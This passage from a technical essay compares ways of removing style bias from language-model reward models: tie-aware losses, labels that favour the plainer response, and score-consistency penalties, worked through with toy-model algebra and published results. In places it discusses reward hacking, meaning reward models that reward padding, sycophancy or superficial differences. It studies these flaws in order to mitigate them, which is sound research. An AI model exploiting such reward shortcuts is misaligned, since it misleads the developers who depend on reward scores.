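In the toy model, elaborate answers won 70 of 100 ordinary comparisons and w is the extra score for being elaborate. With Rao–Kupper, ν fixed at 5 and n ties added, the loss apart from a constant is

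L(w) = −(70 + n) log σ(w − log 5) − (30 + n) log σ(−w − log 5)

Setting the slope to zero and writing x for e^w gives a quadratic equation:

(30 + n) x² − 200x − (70 + n) = 0

Without ties, the solution is x = 7, so w = log 7, or about 1.95. With 100 ties, x is about 2.15 and w is about 0.76.

| Ties added | Balanced ties, ordinary loss | Rao–Kupper, ν = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
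| 300 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The two columns are on different scales. With ν = 5, the model gives two equally good responses a two-thirds probability of a tie. The 100 ordinary comparisons contain no ties, and the model can fit this only with a large gap between the scores. Other score gaps learned from strict preferences are stretched in the same way. If an answer with better content wins 62% of its comparisons with another answer, again with no ties, the ordinary loss puts the two 0.5 points apart, while Rao–Kupper with ν = 5 puts them 1.31 points apart.

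Adding 100 ties reduces the style weight from 1.7 to 0.8 times that content gap under the ordinary loss, and from 1.5 to 0.6 times under Rao–Kupper. Rao–Kupper ties remove somewhat more of the bias, mainly because each one counts as a full win for both responses instead of half a win. A developer could get much the same effect with the ordinary loss by adding more balanced ties.

The change of scale also matters when the policy trains against the reward model. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If all scores double, the same penalty has half its former weight, so it needs retuning after a change to the loss or ν.

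### How tie-aware losses came into preference training

In 2024, three groups brought these models into preference training for language models. All three worked mainly with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, studied what goes wrong when people see a tie but have to pick a winner. They assumed that people's judgments follow Rao–Kupper and that people who see a tie pick at random. A reward model trained with the ordinary loss then learns margins that are too small. For example, if ν is 5 and the true margin is 2, the better response wins outright 60% of the time and is picked in half of the 38% of comparisons that are ties. It is therefore labeled the winner about 79% of the time, which the ordinary loss fits with a margin of 1.30. The shortfall is at most log((1 + ν²)/2ν), or 0.96 for ν = 5, and it never changes which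 response scores higher.

Their correction undoes this shrinkage during training and needs no tie labels. On a public dataset of human preferences from Anthropic, it raised the test accuracy of a 160-million-parameter model from 53.3% to 55.8% with ν = 2, 60.4% with ν = 5 and 59.6% with ν = 10. The group therefore used ν = 5 from then on. These results are weak evidence for a default, since they come from one very small model and the group chose ν by test accuracy.

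Liu and colleagues also had two language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, look for ties in the same dataset. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter models with either the tie-aware loss or ordinary DPO, and had each labeler judge the models trained on the other's labels. The tie-aware model won more often as the share of ties in the training data rose. When Llama labeled and Qwen judged, the tie-aware model won more than half the time once ties made up over 20% of the data. It did slightly worse when the roles were swapped.

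*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* reports experiments on translation and summarisation. For Chinese to English, the researchers sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair, which gave about 16,000 of each. Ordinary DPO did worse when they added the tied pairs and labelled the slightly higher-scoring translation the winner. With the Rao–Kupper (ν = 3) or Davidson (ν = 1) loss, the drop disappeared, and the trained model stayed closer to its starting point for the same quality.

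After training on clear pairs alone, the margins of held-out tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, so the model had strong preferences between translations of nearly equal quality. Adding ties as wins reduced the standard deviation to 4.8, while the Davidson loss reduced it to 2.0 and the Rao–Kupper loss to 1.3. Clear pairs still had an average margin of 4.6 under Davidson and 2.9 under Rao–Kupper.

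In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) used Rao–Kupper with a much smaller threshold, log ν = 0.5, which makes responses with equal rewards tie about a quarter of the time. They built training sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4. Ties, meaning pairs whose responses had the same score, made up 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of a set. In one of their examples, which is nearly a style-only pair, two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois give the same facts in a different order, and one adds a line stating 95% confidence. GPT-4 gave both 8.5, but a widely used version of the dataset lists one as the winner.

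Models trained with the tie-aware loss generally predicted preferences better than models trained with DPO. It is less clear whether the ties themselves helped. With Mistral-7B and log ν = 0.5, making 20% of the UltraFeedback pairs ties lowered test accuracy from 77.3% to 76.9%. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, making 17% of the pairs ties raised accuracy from 77.5% to 77.9%, while DPO's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. The tests contained only pairs with a clear winner, so they didn't measure how well a model recognises ties.

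The three groups disagree about ν. Guo and colleagues found that results changed little for log ν between 0.1 and 0.5, but one of four runs diverged at 0.8 and three of four at 1.2. The other groups trained without trouble at log ν of 1.10 (ν = 3) and 1.61 (ν = 5). Guo and colleagues attribute the divergence to vanishing gradients, but in their own formula a larger ν strengthens the gradient on strict pairs. A more likely cause is that this stronger gradient drives the margins too far for the learning rate. Ties limit the margins, and on UltraFeedback both of the larger settings diverged without ties but trained with them.

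### Did the third outcome cause the gains?

In all of these comparisons, the baseline was DPO with each tie entered as a win for one response. This did worse than using a loss that accounts for ties. None of the groups tried balanced tie labels, so the results don't show that a third outcome is better than those.

DPO multiplies its margins by a constant, β, which controls how far the policy may move from its starting point. Halving the margin is the same as halving β, so by the algebra above, Davidson's loss at ν = 1 is twice the loss of DPO with balanced ties at half the β. Any advantage Davidson has over DPO at ν = 1 must come from the change in β or from no longer naming one response in each tie as the winner.

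In its summarisation experiment, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* reversed the winner in every tied pair and trained DPO again. The resulting summaries beat human-written ones 60.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% before the reversal, which suggests that the winners in the ties were close to arbitrary. At the same β, the Davidson loss reached 68.8% and the Rao–Kupper loss 68.0%. These are large gains, but a developer might get them from balanced labels and a smaller β, without a tie parameter.

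### Use in video reward models

The tie-aware loss has since spread to video. *Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tencent reward model that scores generated videos and is used to train a fast video generator. The reward model's loss, Rao–Kupper with ν = 5, comes from the 2025 paper *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*.

Five annotators rated videos from 1 to 3 on motion, match to the prompt and visual quality. The team weighted these ratings 2, 2 and 1, and called a pair a tie if the weighted totals differed by at most 1. The number of ties therefore depended on a cut-off the team chose, even with human raters. Another 17,000 of the 64,390 pairs could never be ties, because the team always labeled real videos as better than generated ones, and videos made in many steps as better than those made in a few.

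Cheng and colleagues also encountered the constant push to widen margins on strict preferences. On easy pairs, such as real against generated videos, their reward model kept widening the margin by picking up superficial differences. Capping the margin of easy pairs at the average margin of hard ones stopped this and raised accuracy on a benchmark of human video preferences from 62.2% to 72.2%. The tie-aware loss had not prevented the problem, and the Rao–Kupper threshold adds to the push. Their experiments don't isolate the tie loss's effect, and their overall training objective, as written, uses the ordinary logistic loss.

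### Why ν is hard to fit with synthetic ties

When people can declare ties, a developer can estimate ν from the data along with the scores, and its value reflects how readily those people declare ties. Seymour and Hernandez (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley–Terry Models with Ties*, do this outside AI. They asked professionals in two English counties which of two local areas had the higher rate of honour-based abuse. Judges in earlier surveys had found it tiring to choose between similar areas, so the new surveys also allowed the answer that the rates were about equal. In one county 122 of 877 answers were ties (13.9%), and in the other 199 of 766 (26.0%). The model estimates log ν from these answers.

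A style-only pair with a tie label contains no such judgment. The developer created the pair and labeled it a tie, and would have labeled ten times as many pairs the same way. If ν is trainable, each of these pairs pushes it up, because a larger ν always makes a tie more probable. The fitted ν then mostly reflects how many pairs the developer added.

This can cancel the correction that the ties were meant to provide. In the toy model, all pairs set an elaborate answer against a plain one, so the fit can match the shares of wins, losses and ties exactly. For Rao–Kupper this gives

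e^(2w) = 70(70 + n) / [30(30 + n)] and ν² = (70 + n)(30 + n) / (70 × 30)

| Ties added | Fitted ν, Rao–Kupper | Style weight, Rao–Kupper | Style weight, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 300 | 7.6 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 22.9 | 0.44 | 0.85 |

As the developer adds ties, the style weight w in the Rao–Kupper model levels off at 0.42, half its original value. In the Davidson model, w doesn't change. That model sets the odds of a win against a loss to e^w, and those odds are still 70 to 30, so the added ties change only the tie parameter ν.

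The toy model is an extreme case because its ordinary comparisons and its ties have the same margin. In real data, the ordinary comparisons also differ in content. A reward model can then fit both the ties and the ordinary comparisons by giving content more weight and style less, which is what the developer wants. But a rising ν still weakens every tie's pull on the margin, so the ties lose part of their effect.

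### Fixing ν, fitting it on human ties, or dropping it

The simplest remedy is to fix ν before training. More ties then always shrink the style weight, as they do with ν = 5 in the toy model. But nothing in the data supports the chosen value. Published choices range from 1.65 to 5, which put the probability of a tie between equal responses anywhere from a quarter to two thirds. The predicted tie probabilities therefore rest on an assumption, though the model may still rank responses well.

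A developer with human votes that include ties can estimate ν from those votes alone and freeze it before adding the style-only pairs. Training on everything at once also works if the synthetic ties cannot change ν. Guo and colleagues counted 29.4% ties in a public set of Chatbot Arena conversations, which gives a lower bound on ν. Ties are most likely when scores are equal, so equally scored responses must tie at least 29.4% of the time, and under Rao–Kupper this requires ν to be at least 1.83.

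The accuracy of such an estimate depends on the tie labels. Liu and colleagues used Llama and Qwen to label the same dataset of more than 160,000 pairs, and Llama labeled 847 pairs as ties while Qwen labeled 3,553. Fitting ν to Qwen's labels would give a higher value for the same responses. Human judges also differ in how readily they call a tie, and the wording of the question matters too, so ν should be estimated from tie labels collected with the same kind of rater and instructions as the strict preferences.

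Under a tie-aware loss, a tie label on a style-only pair means that people would call the two responses equal. This can be false even when ν is frozen. If raters split evenly because they have strong and opposite tastes in formatting, the correct label is a balanced tie rather than a third-outcome tie.

The remaining option is to drop ν and use balanced labels in the ordinary loss. This sacrifices very little when every human judgment in the dataset has a winner and every tie is synthetic, because such data contain no information about how often people are indifferent. With ν fixed, both models also reduce to small changes in the ordinary loss. Davidson at ν = 1 becomes the ordinary loss with doubled scores, and Rao–Kupper becomes the ordinary loss with a required lead and each tie entered in both orders. The tie parameter is worth its extra complexity when raters were allowed to declare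 ties and the developer wants the reward model to predict them.

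## Preferring the plainer response

Training on a tie with any of these losses pulls the two scores together. A developer can instead label the plainer response the winner. This requires only the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and can give the plainer response the higher score.

The most direct argument for this label is that it is correct. If two answers contain the same facts, the longer one takes more time to read and teaches the reader nothing more. The padded basil answer takes more than twice as long to read as the plain sentence, and the developer pays to generate every extra word. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that length bias conflicts with people's preferences, especially when they want concise and accurate answers. In a study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people shown a longer and a shorter rewrite of the same answer preferred the longer one only about a third of the time.

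A second reason to prefer the plainer response applies even if that response is no better. Ordinary comparisons favour elaborate answers, and labelling plainer responses as preferred can cancel that effect. In the toy model, elaborate answers won 70 comparisons and lost 30. Adding 40 plainer-preferred pairs makes the record 70 to 70 and brings the style weight w to zero. Balanced ties reduce the weight much more slowly. Adding 1,000 of them still leaves it at 0.07, which 35 plainer-preferred pairs would also achieve.

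Researchers have deliberately biased reward models with small numbers of one-sided style labels. To test a debiasing method, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) started from 71,600 comparisons with clear quality differences. It then added roughly 500 pairs (0.7% of the training pairs) in which a bold version of a response beat an identical unformatted one, and roughly 1,000 (1.4%) in which a list version won. A developer who adds pairs in which the plainer response wins pushes the reward model in the opposite direction. Small numbers can be enough because the two responses in each pair differ only in style, so content can't explain the label.

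The two arguments imply different targets for the style weight. If people prefer plain answers, the weight should end up below zero by an amount that reflects the strength of that preference. If the label is only a counterweight, the weight should end up at exactly zero. The loss for a strict preference has no minimum at either point.

### Why the push continues past zero

As before, m is the plainer response's score minus the elaborate one's. Labeling the plainer response as preferred gives the loss −log σ(m), whose slope is −σ(−m), so each training step raises m with strength σ(−m). A balanced tie raises m with strength σ(−m) − ½, so the plainer-preferred label adds a constant upward push of ½ to the tie's effect.

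| Elaborate response's lead | Push toward the plainer response, balanced tie | Push, plainer-preferred label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −1 | −0.23 | 0.27 |
| −3 | −0.45 | 0.05 |

When the two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives the plainer one a 50% chance of winning. Labeling the plainer response as preferred counts as a win, so training raises that chance. Once the plainer response scores higher, this label keeps widening the gap, while a tie label pushes the scores back together.

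Only the ordinary comparisons resist this. At w = 0 in the toy model, they pull the style weight up with a total strength of 70 − 50 = 20. Each plainer-preferred pair pulls it down with strength 0.5, so 40 pairs balance them exactly. With n pairs, the fitted weight is

w = log [70 / (30 + n)]

With 100 pairs, the weight on formatting is −0.62. The policy now gains 0.62 points by removing formatting, and a plain answer outscores an elaborate one whose content is half a point better. On the original comparisons, the model predicts that elaborate answers win 35% of the time, although they actually won 70%, and it ranks only 30 of the 100 pairs correctly.

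Some styles may hardly appear in the ordinary data. For example, if no ordinary response contains emojis, no ordinary comparison offsets the labels against them, so even a few pairs labeled that way keep lowering the reward model's weight on emojis for as long as training continues.

### Ways to limit the push

The simplest way to limit plainer-preferred pairs is to fix their ratio to ordinary pairs. In the toy model, the right number to add is the surplus of elaborate wins over losses. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, that surplus was 31 per 100 pairs that differed in their use of lists and 9 per 100 that differed in jargon, so one ratio can't suit every style. Some elaborate answers also won on content, and if the reward model already credits those wins to content, adding the full surplus overcorrects. A safer method is to add pairs in small batches and stop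 when the average margin on held-out style-only pairs reaches zero.

A developer can also use the same measurement for early stopping. If they fine-tune the biased toy model on the original comparisons plus 100 pairs labeled in favor of the plainer response, the style weight falls from 0.85 toward −0.62, and they can stop when it reaches zero. This doesn't work when training from scratch, because the weight starts at zero and immediately goes negative. It also works poorly for several styles at once, since their weights cross zero at different times.

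A third option is to cap the margin m. With the loss −log σ(min(m, 0)), a pair affects training only while the elaborate response scores higher. In the toy model, 40 or more capped pairs bring the weight to exactly zero, which balanced ties never do. The capped pairs outweigh the ordinary comparisons and lower the weight while it is positive, but if it becomes negative, only the ordinary comparisons affect it, and they raise it. A cap above zero would let the plainer response score slightly higher. The drawback is that the gradient switches on and off abruptly at the cap, so margins will jitter around it in small-batch training.

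The last option is a soft target between a tie and a strict preference. A target of 0.6 means that people would choose the plainer response 60% of the time. The push then has strength 0.6 − σ(m), which is zero when the plainer response leads by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With a target of t, the toy model's weight is

w = log [(70 + (1 − t)n) / (30 + tn)]

| Pairs added | Balanced tie (t = 0.5) | Soft target (t = 0.6) | Plainer-preferred (t = 1) | Plainer-preferred, capped at zero |
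|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 40 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.20 | −0.62 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −1.55 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | −0.29 | −2.69 | 0 |

With a target of 0.6, the weight reaches zero after 200 pairs and can never fall below −0.41. The soft target suits a developer who believes that people mildly prefer plain answers, because a strict label would treat that preference as unanimous.

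### Training reward models against exaggerated styles

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how style affects the preferences of four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same comparisons. They studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones).

For each feature, the researchers used 100 prompts and had GPT-4o produce two versions of an answer, one with the feature exaggerated. The prompts for length, structure and jargon were real questions from Chatbot Arena. The prompts for sycophancy expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy. The prompts for vagueness asked about research on language processing. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Judging vagueness required expert knowledge, so the researchers judged those pairs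 themselves.

They used two metrics:

- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which the exaggerated version gets the higher score. People have a skew too, the share of pairs in which the majority chose the exaggerated version. The *skew difference* is the gap between the two.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority favour different versions. Despite its name, it compares choices, not probabilities.

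For length, the reward models' average skew was 60.1% and people's was 33.7%, a skew difference of 26.4 points. Even when a model's skew matches people's, miscalibration can be high if the model and people favour the exaggerated version on different prompts.

To build training pairs, the researchers searched the reward models' training data for comparisons in which neither response showed the feature. GPT-4o rewrote the losing response to exaggerate the feature, and the researchers labeled the original winner as preferred over this rewrite. This gave 1,000 pairs each for length and vagueness, 750 each for structure and jargon, and 500 for sycophancy. For structure and jargon, they added 250 examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the data closer to ordinary conversations. They fine-tuned each reward model separately for each feature, with three passes through the data.

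Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average skew difference fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The effects varied widely between features, as these changes in percentage points show:

| Feature | Change in skew (95% interval) | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
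| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The whole improvement in average miscalibration comes from vagueness and jargon. Miscalibration on the other three features rose slightly in total, and none of the individual changes is clearly different from zero. This matters for style-only pairs because those three features include length and structure, which are the closest to pure style. A preference against vague answers is partly a preference for better content, since a vague answer lacks specifics that the reader wanted.

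The experiment also suggests that a modest number of pairs is enough. When the researchers trained one model on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, its length skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, almost as much as it did with 1,000 pairs for length alone. Its jargon skew fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the 20.9% measured for people.

### Overcorrection

After fine-tuning, miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, which Bharadwaj and colleagues call overcorrection. Before fine-tuning, the reward models favoured structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often. Fine-tuning made them favour both less often, which moved them away from people's choices.

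Both rises are small enough to be chance. But they are also to be expected, because the loss on a preference label lowers the score of the exaggerated style whether or not the reward model overvalues it. Measuring the skew before training would have shown that these two features needed no correction. A tie label would also have weakened the preference for lists, but only until the two responses scored equally.

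A similar overshoot probably explains why several of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested were biased against long answers.

### What changes when the winner also has better content

The training pairs in this experiment differ in content as well as style. The original winner is usually plainer than the rewritten loser and also has better content, so the label can be correct even if people don't care about style.

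The difference in content also weakens the push on style. Suppose the winner's content is worth 2 points more and the elaborate style is worth 0.85. The winner then leads by 1.15, so the push has strength 0.24 instead of the 0.70 for equal content. Once the style weight reaches zero, the push is 0.12 instead of 0.50. If the content scores stay fixed, the toy model needs 168 such pairs to bring the style weight to zero, compared with 40 style-only pairs. Adding 300 of these pairs gives a weight of −0.30, compared with −1.55 for 300 style-only pairs.

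Labeling the plainer response as preferred in pairs that differ only in style should therefore correct a bias faster than in this experiment, and overshoot further. The fine-tuning data for length, vagueness and sycophancy included no ordinary comparisons to counteract the correction, so the changes probably stayed moderate because the training was short and the winning responses had better content.

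He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, use the same construction but keep a rewrite only if the original winner is still better in substance. They also automate the choice of features by training a language model to describe, in one sentence, what a reward model might be rewarding. Another model then adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A description passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it.

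From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, this process found six suspicious habits, including padding, polished wording and repeating the user's details back to them. The researchers used such findings to fine-tune three reward models, and compared the results with those from fine-tuning on the same amount of general preference data. The table gives scores on a reward-hacking benchmark, overall and for the items about style.

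| Reward model | Overall: before | Overall: general data | Overall: targeted pairs | Style: before | Style: general data | Style: targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 74.6 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 72.0 | 75.7 | 75.1 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 80.3 | 79.8 | 79.8 |

Targeted pairs gave the best overall score for every model, but general data produced more than half of the gain. On the style items, targeted pairs never beat general data. On a second benchmark, which measures biases in judging, they beat general data by 5.3 and 4.4 points on the two older models but by only 0.3 on Skywork. These results are useful evidence for preferences against shortcuts in general, but weak evidence for preferences against formatting.

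It is also hard to decide what counts as style. One of the six listed habits is adding a precise statement of uncertainty, which may be decoration but may also be something the reader needs. A reward model that learns to penalise such statements will favour answers that leave out real uncertainty.

### Ties compared with deliberate and slight preferences

Thornley and colleagues compare ties with two kinds of strict preference. In what they call an aimed preference, the developer builds a pair so that the better response scores lower on a spurious feature. A slight preference comes from inspecting two nearly equal responses and deciding which is a little better. They base their argument for ties on how the loss works, since they didn't test either alternative experimentally.

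They accept that deliberately labeling the plainer response as preferred corrects more per example, especially when the bias is small. By the formulas above, if the elaborate response leads by 0.1, this label corrects the bias 21 times as strongly as a balanced tie. They also say that ties correct nearly as much when the bias is large, but this depends on how the developer enters the tie. At a lead of 3, the preference label has a strength of 0.95, compared with 0.91 for a tie entered in both orders at full weight and an average of 0.45 for a tie entered with a soft target or a random winner.

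Thornley and colleagues point out that training on ties stops adjusting the two responses' scores once they are equal, while too many deliberate preferences for the plainer response make the model averse to the stylistic feature. A deliberate preference also requires the developer to name and measure the feature, whereas ties work on any feature that differs within the pairs.

Always preferring the plainer response can also teach the reward model to favour differences the developer hasn't noticed. Suppose the rewriting tool makes answers less confident whenever it shortens them. Labelling these pairs as ties would only reduce the weight the model gives to confidence, but labelling the plainer response as better teaches it to reward hesitation, so the developer replaces a bias toward length with an unnoticed bias toward hesitant answers.

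Slight preferences can teach the model something about content, but that benefit shrinks to nothing as the two responses approach equal quality. If the responses are further apart in quality, the better one will tend to have more of the spurious feature too, as in the ordinary data. Slight preferences also take more work, because someone has to decide which of two nearly equal answers is better. Style is most likely to sway that decision when content gives little reason to choose.

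This could backfire in the toy model. If judges pick the elaborate response in 60 of 100 nearly equal pairs, the style weight falls from 0.85 to 0.62, whereas labeling all 100 pairs as ties lowers it to 0.41. If judges pick the elaborate response 80 times, the weight rises to 1.10. At 70 times, the weight stays at 0.85, because elaborate answers won 70% of the original comparisons.

A defender of plainer-preferred labels can answer much of this. Swayed judges are a problem for slight-preference labels, but a developer can assign plainer-preferred labels without judges, by counting words or formatting marks. Developers do have to name the feature, but they already know about length and lists, and tools such as the one by He and colleagues can suggest others. The uncapped loss has no stopping point, but a cap at zero supplies one. Ties never quite make the scores equal while the ordinary data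 favour elaborate answers, and equal scores are the wrong target if readers value brevity.

This reply is strongest when the developer checks the margin on held-out pairs and trusts the rewrites. A faulty rewrite does more harm under a plainer-preferred label than under a tie. Suppose shortening an answer removes a necessary warning, and the reward model correctly scores the full version 1 point higher. A tie label pushes to shrink that gap with strength 0.23, and a plainer-preferred label does so with strength 0.73. The tie would stop pushing once the scores were equal, but the preference would go on to teach the model to score the answer without the warning higher.

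## Giving no label and penalising score differences

Labelling a style-only pair as a tie, or labelling the plainer response as preferred, adds the pair to the training data as if someone had compared the two responses. A developer can instead keep these pairs out of the preference data and add a consistency penalty to the loss for differences between the two responses' scores.

### Why leave the pair unlabelled?

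The Bradley–Terry loss treats every label as an observation of what people choose. A developer who generates a style-only pair hasn't observed a choice. The developer requires the model's score to stay the same when only the style changes, so this requirement should enter the loss as a constraint.

Under a tie-aware loss with a trainable tie parameter ν, synthetic ties push ν up. In the toy model with Davidson's loss, this cancelled their whole effect on the style weight. A penalty on score differences doesn't involve ν, so it lowers the style weight, and the model learns how common ties are from the human data alone.

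Some reward models cannot use preference labels because they learn to predict the ratings of single responses. A penalty on the difference between two responses' scores needs only those scores, so it works with any training method. It also works on prompts for which nobody has rated or compared any responses, because the developer can generate a response and rewrite it in a different style. Synthetic tie labels can be used on these prompts too, but only for models that learn from comparisons.

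If readers prefer the shorter response, though, equal scores are as wrong under a penalty as under a tie label.

### The squared penalty

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model this way on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses from open-ended conversations. For a prompt x, a response y with rating s, and a paraphrase y′ of that response, their loss is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

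where r is the model's score and α is the weight of the penalty. They set α to 10 and had Llama-3-70B write the paraphrases.

As a control, they trained another model on the same paraphrases as extra data, giving each one the original's rating. This also pulls the two scores together. If d is the difference between the scores and r̄ is their average, the control's loss for a pair is

(r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, y′) − s)² = 2(r̄ − s)² + d²/2

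The control therefore also contains a squared penalty, but the penalty has only a quarter of the weight given to fitting the rating. In the explicit version, the penalty has ten times the weight of the fit.

They then measured how much ranking accuracy fell when they altered the test pairs, for instance by paraphrasing them, adding typos or swapping answer formats. Each cell below lists results for the standard model, the control and the model with the penalty, in that order.

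| Test pairs | Accuracy on original pairs (%) | Drop on paraphrases (points) | Drop on other alterations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 / 93.0 / 90.5 | 5.0 / 3.1 / 1.4 | 15.9 / 12.7 / 8.3 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 / 67.5 / 66.4 | 6.6 / 6.8 / 6.4 | 17.1 / 13.3 / 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6 / 79.8 / 78.9 | 11.8 / 2.4 / 3.9 | 9.1 / 7.4 / 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 / 85.2 / 84.9 | 4.9 / 4.9 / 5.5 | 21.9 / 19.3 / 16.6 |

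The penalty roughly halved the drop on other alterations for both kinds of chat, although the model had trained only on paraphrases. The control achieved about half that improvement. On an alteration that inserts distracting text before the prompt, the drop kept shrinking as the researchers raised α.

The transfer is somewhat puzzling, because the penalty often helped less on paraphrases themselves. It barely changed the drop from paraphrasing on hard chat and slightly increased it on reasoning. The penalty may work partly by making scores less sensitive to small changes in general, and only partly by teaching the model to ignore wording.

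Lower accuracy on the original pairs also explains some of the smaller drops. On chat, the overall drop shrank by 7.4 points, of which 3.1 came from lower accuracy on the original pairs and 4.3 from higher accuracy on the altered ones. On safety, the penalised model was less accurate on the altered pairs too (73.1% against 75.3%), which Wu and colleagues attribute to the lack of explicit safety examples in HelpSteer2.

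These results are also only indirect evidence about style-only pairs. Llama wrote the paraphrases under instructions to maintain the style, so the two versions differed in wording much more than in length or formatting.

### Paraphrased instructions for robots

A similar penalty has been useful in robotics, where some reward models use video to rate a robot's progress toward a written goal from 1 to 5. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) kept the video fixed and paraphrased the goal. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on rated videos, penalising the variance of its scores across the paraphrases. With two wordings, the variance is a quarter of the squared score difference, so the variance penalty extends the squared penalty to any number of wordings.

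They counted how often a model gave the same video both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing one (4 or 5), depending on the wording. The table also includes RoboReward-4B, an existing reward model of the same size trained on rated robot videos.

| Change to the instruction | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B with penalty | RoboReward-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 7.6% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| Different sentence structure | 16.8% | 4.8% | 7.2% |
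| Goal described instead of action, or the reverse | 20.0% | 5.7% | 8.6% |

The average error also fell, from about 1 point to between 0.24 and 0.37. But the first column appears to show the model before any fine-tuning, so comparing against it can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of training on ratings. RoboReward-4B is a fairer comparison, and it suggests that training on ratings produced most of the improvement and the penalty added a few points on the two larger changes.

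The penalty here applies to different wordings of the prompt, whereas a style-only pair varies the response. Wu and colleagues also tried paraphrasing prompts for chat reward models, but in preliminary experiments this worked less well than paraphrasing responses.

### Why the scores don't become constant

A reward model that gave every response the same score would have a penalty of zero and would be useless. The main loss prevents this, because a constant score can't fit ratings that vary, and on comparisons it produces a loss of 0.69 per pair, which the model can reduce by scoring winners higher. As long as the rewrites preserve content, the penalty doesn't discourage scoring winners higher for their content, because the part of the score that depends on content cancels between a response and its rewrite.

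If some rewrites lose content, a strong penalty also shrinks the reward for that content. This may be partly why Wu and colleagues' model lost accuracy on the original test pairs. The model may also have stopped using shortcuts that happened to work on those pairs, and that loss would be harmless. A developer who raises α should therefore track accuracy on held-out human comparisons, preferably including some in which people preferred the plainer response.

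### A tie label is nearly a squared penalty

For small margins m, the balanced tie loss expands to

ℓ(m) = log 2 + m²/8 − m⁴/192 + …

At a margin of 1, the m⁴ term is only 4% of the m² term, so a tie label is almost the same as a squared penalty with α = 1/8, whatever the developer believes about how people would choose.

Adding n pairs with a squared penalty to the toy model gives the loss

L(w) = −70 log σ(w) − 30 log σ(−w) + nαw²

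Its slope is 100σ(w) − 70 + 2nαw. With 100 pairs and α = 1/8, the slope is zero at a style weight of about 0.40, compared with 0.41 for 100 balanced ties.

| Style-only pairs added | Balanced ties | Squared penalty, α = 1/8 | Squared penalty, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 300 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Only the product nα matters, so raising α from 1/8 to 1 has the same effect as generating eight times as many pairs. A developer could get a similar effect by giving each tie more weight. Like ties, the penalty shrinks the style weight toward zero but never makes it exactly zero.

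Researchers who study ties already treat the two methods as closely related. Moya and colleagues describe tie training as a form of regularisation, the general name for terms that restrain a model's parameters. In later work on selecting ties, they measure reliance on style by the mean squared margin on held-out ties, which is the squared penalty without α. For log-linear policies, they show that reducing this quantity is, on average, the right way to reduce reliance on spurious features in ordinary comparisons. The result assumes that style differences vary in the same pattern in held-out ties as in ordinary pairs.

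### Where the penalty and the tie label part

As the score difference m grows, the slope of the tie loss levels off at ½, while the slope of the squared penalty, 2αm, keeps increasing.

| Margin | Pull toward equal scores, balanced tie | Pull, squared penalty with α = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

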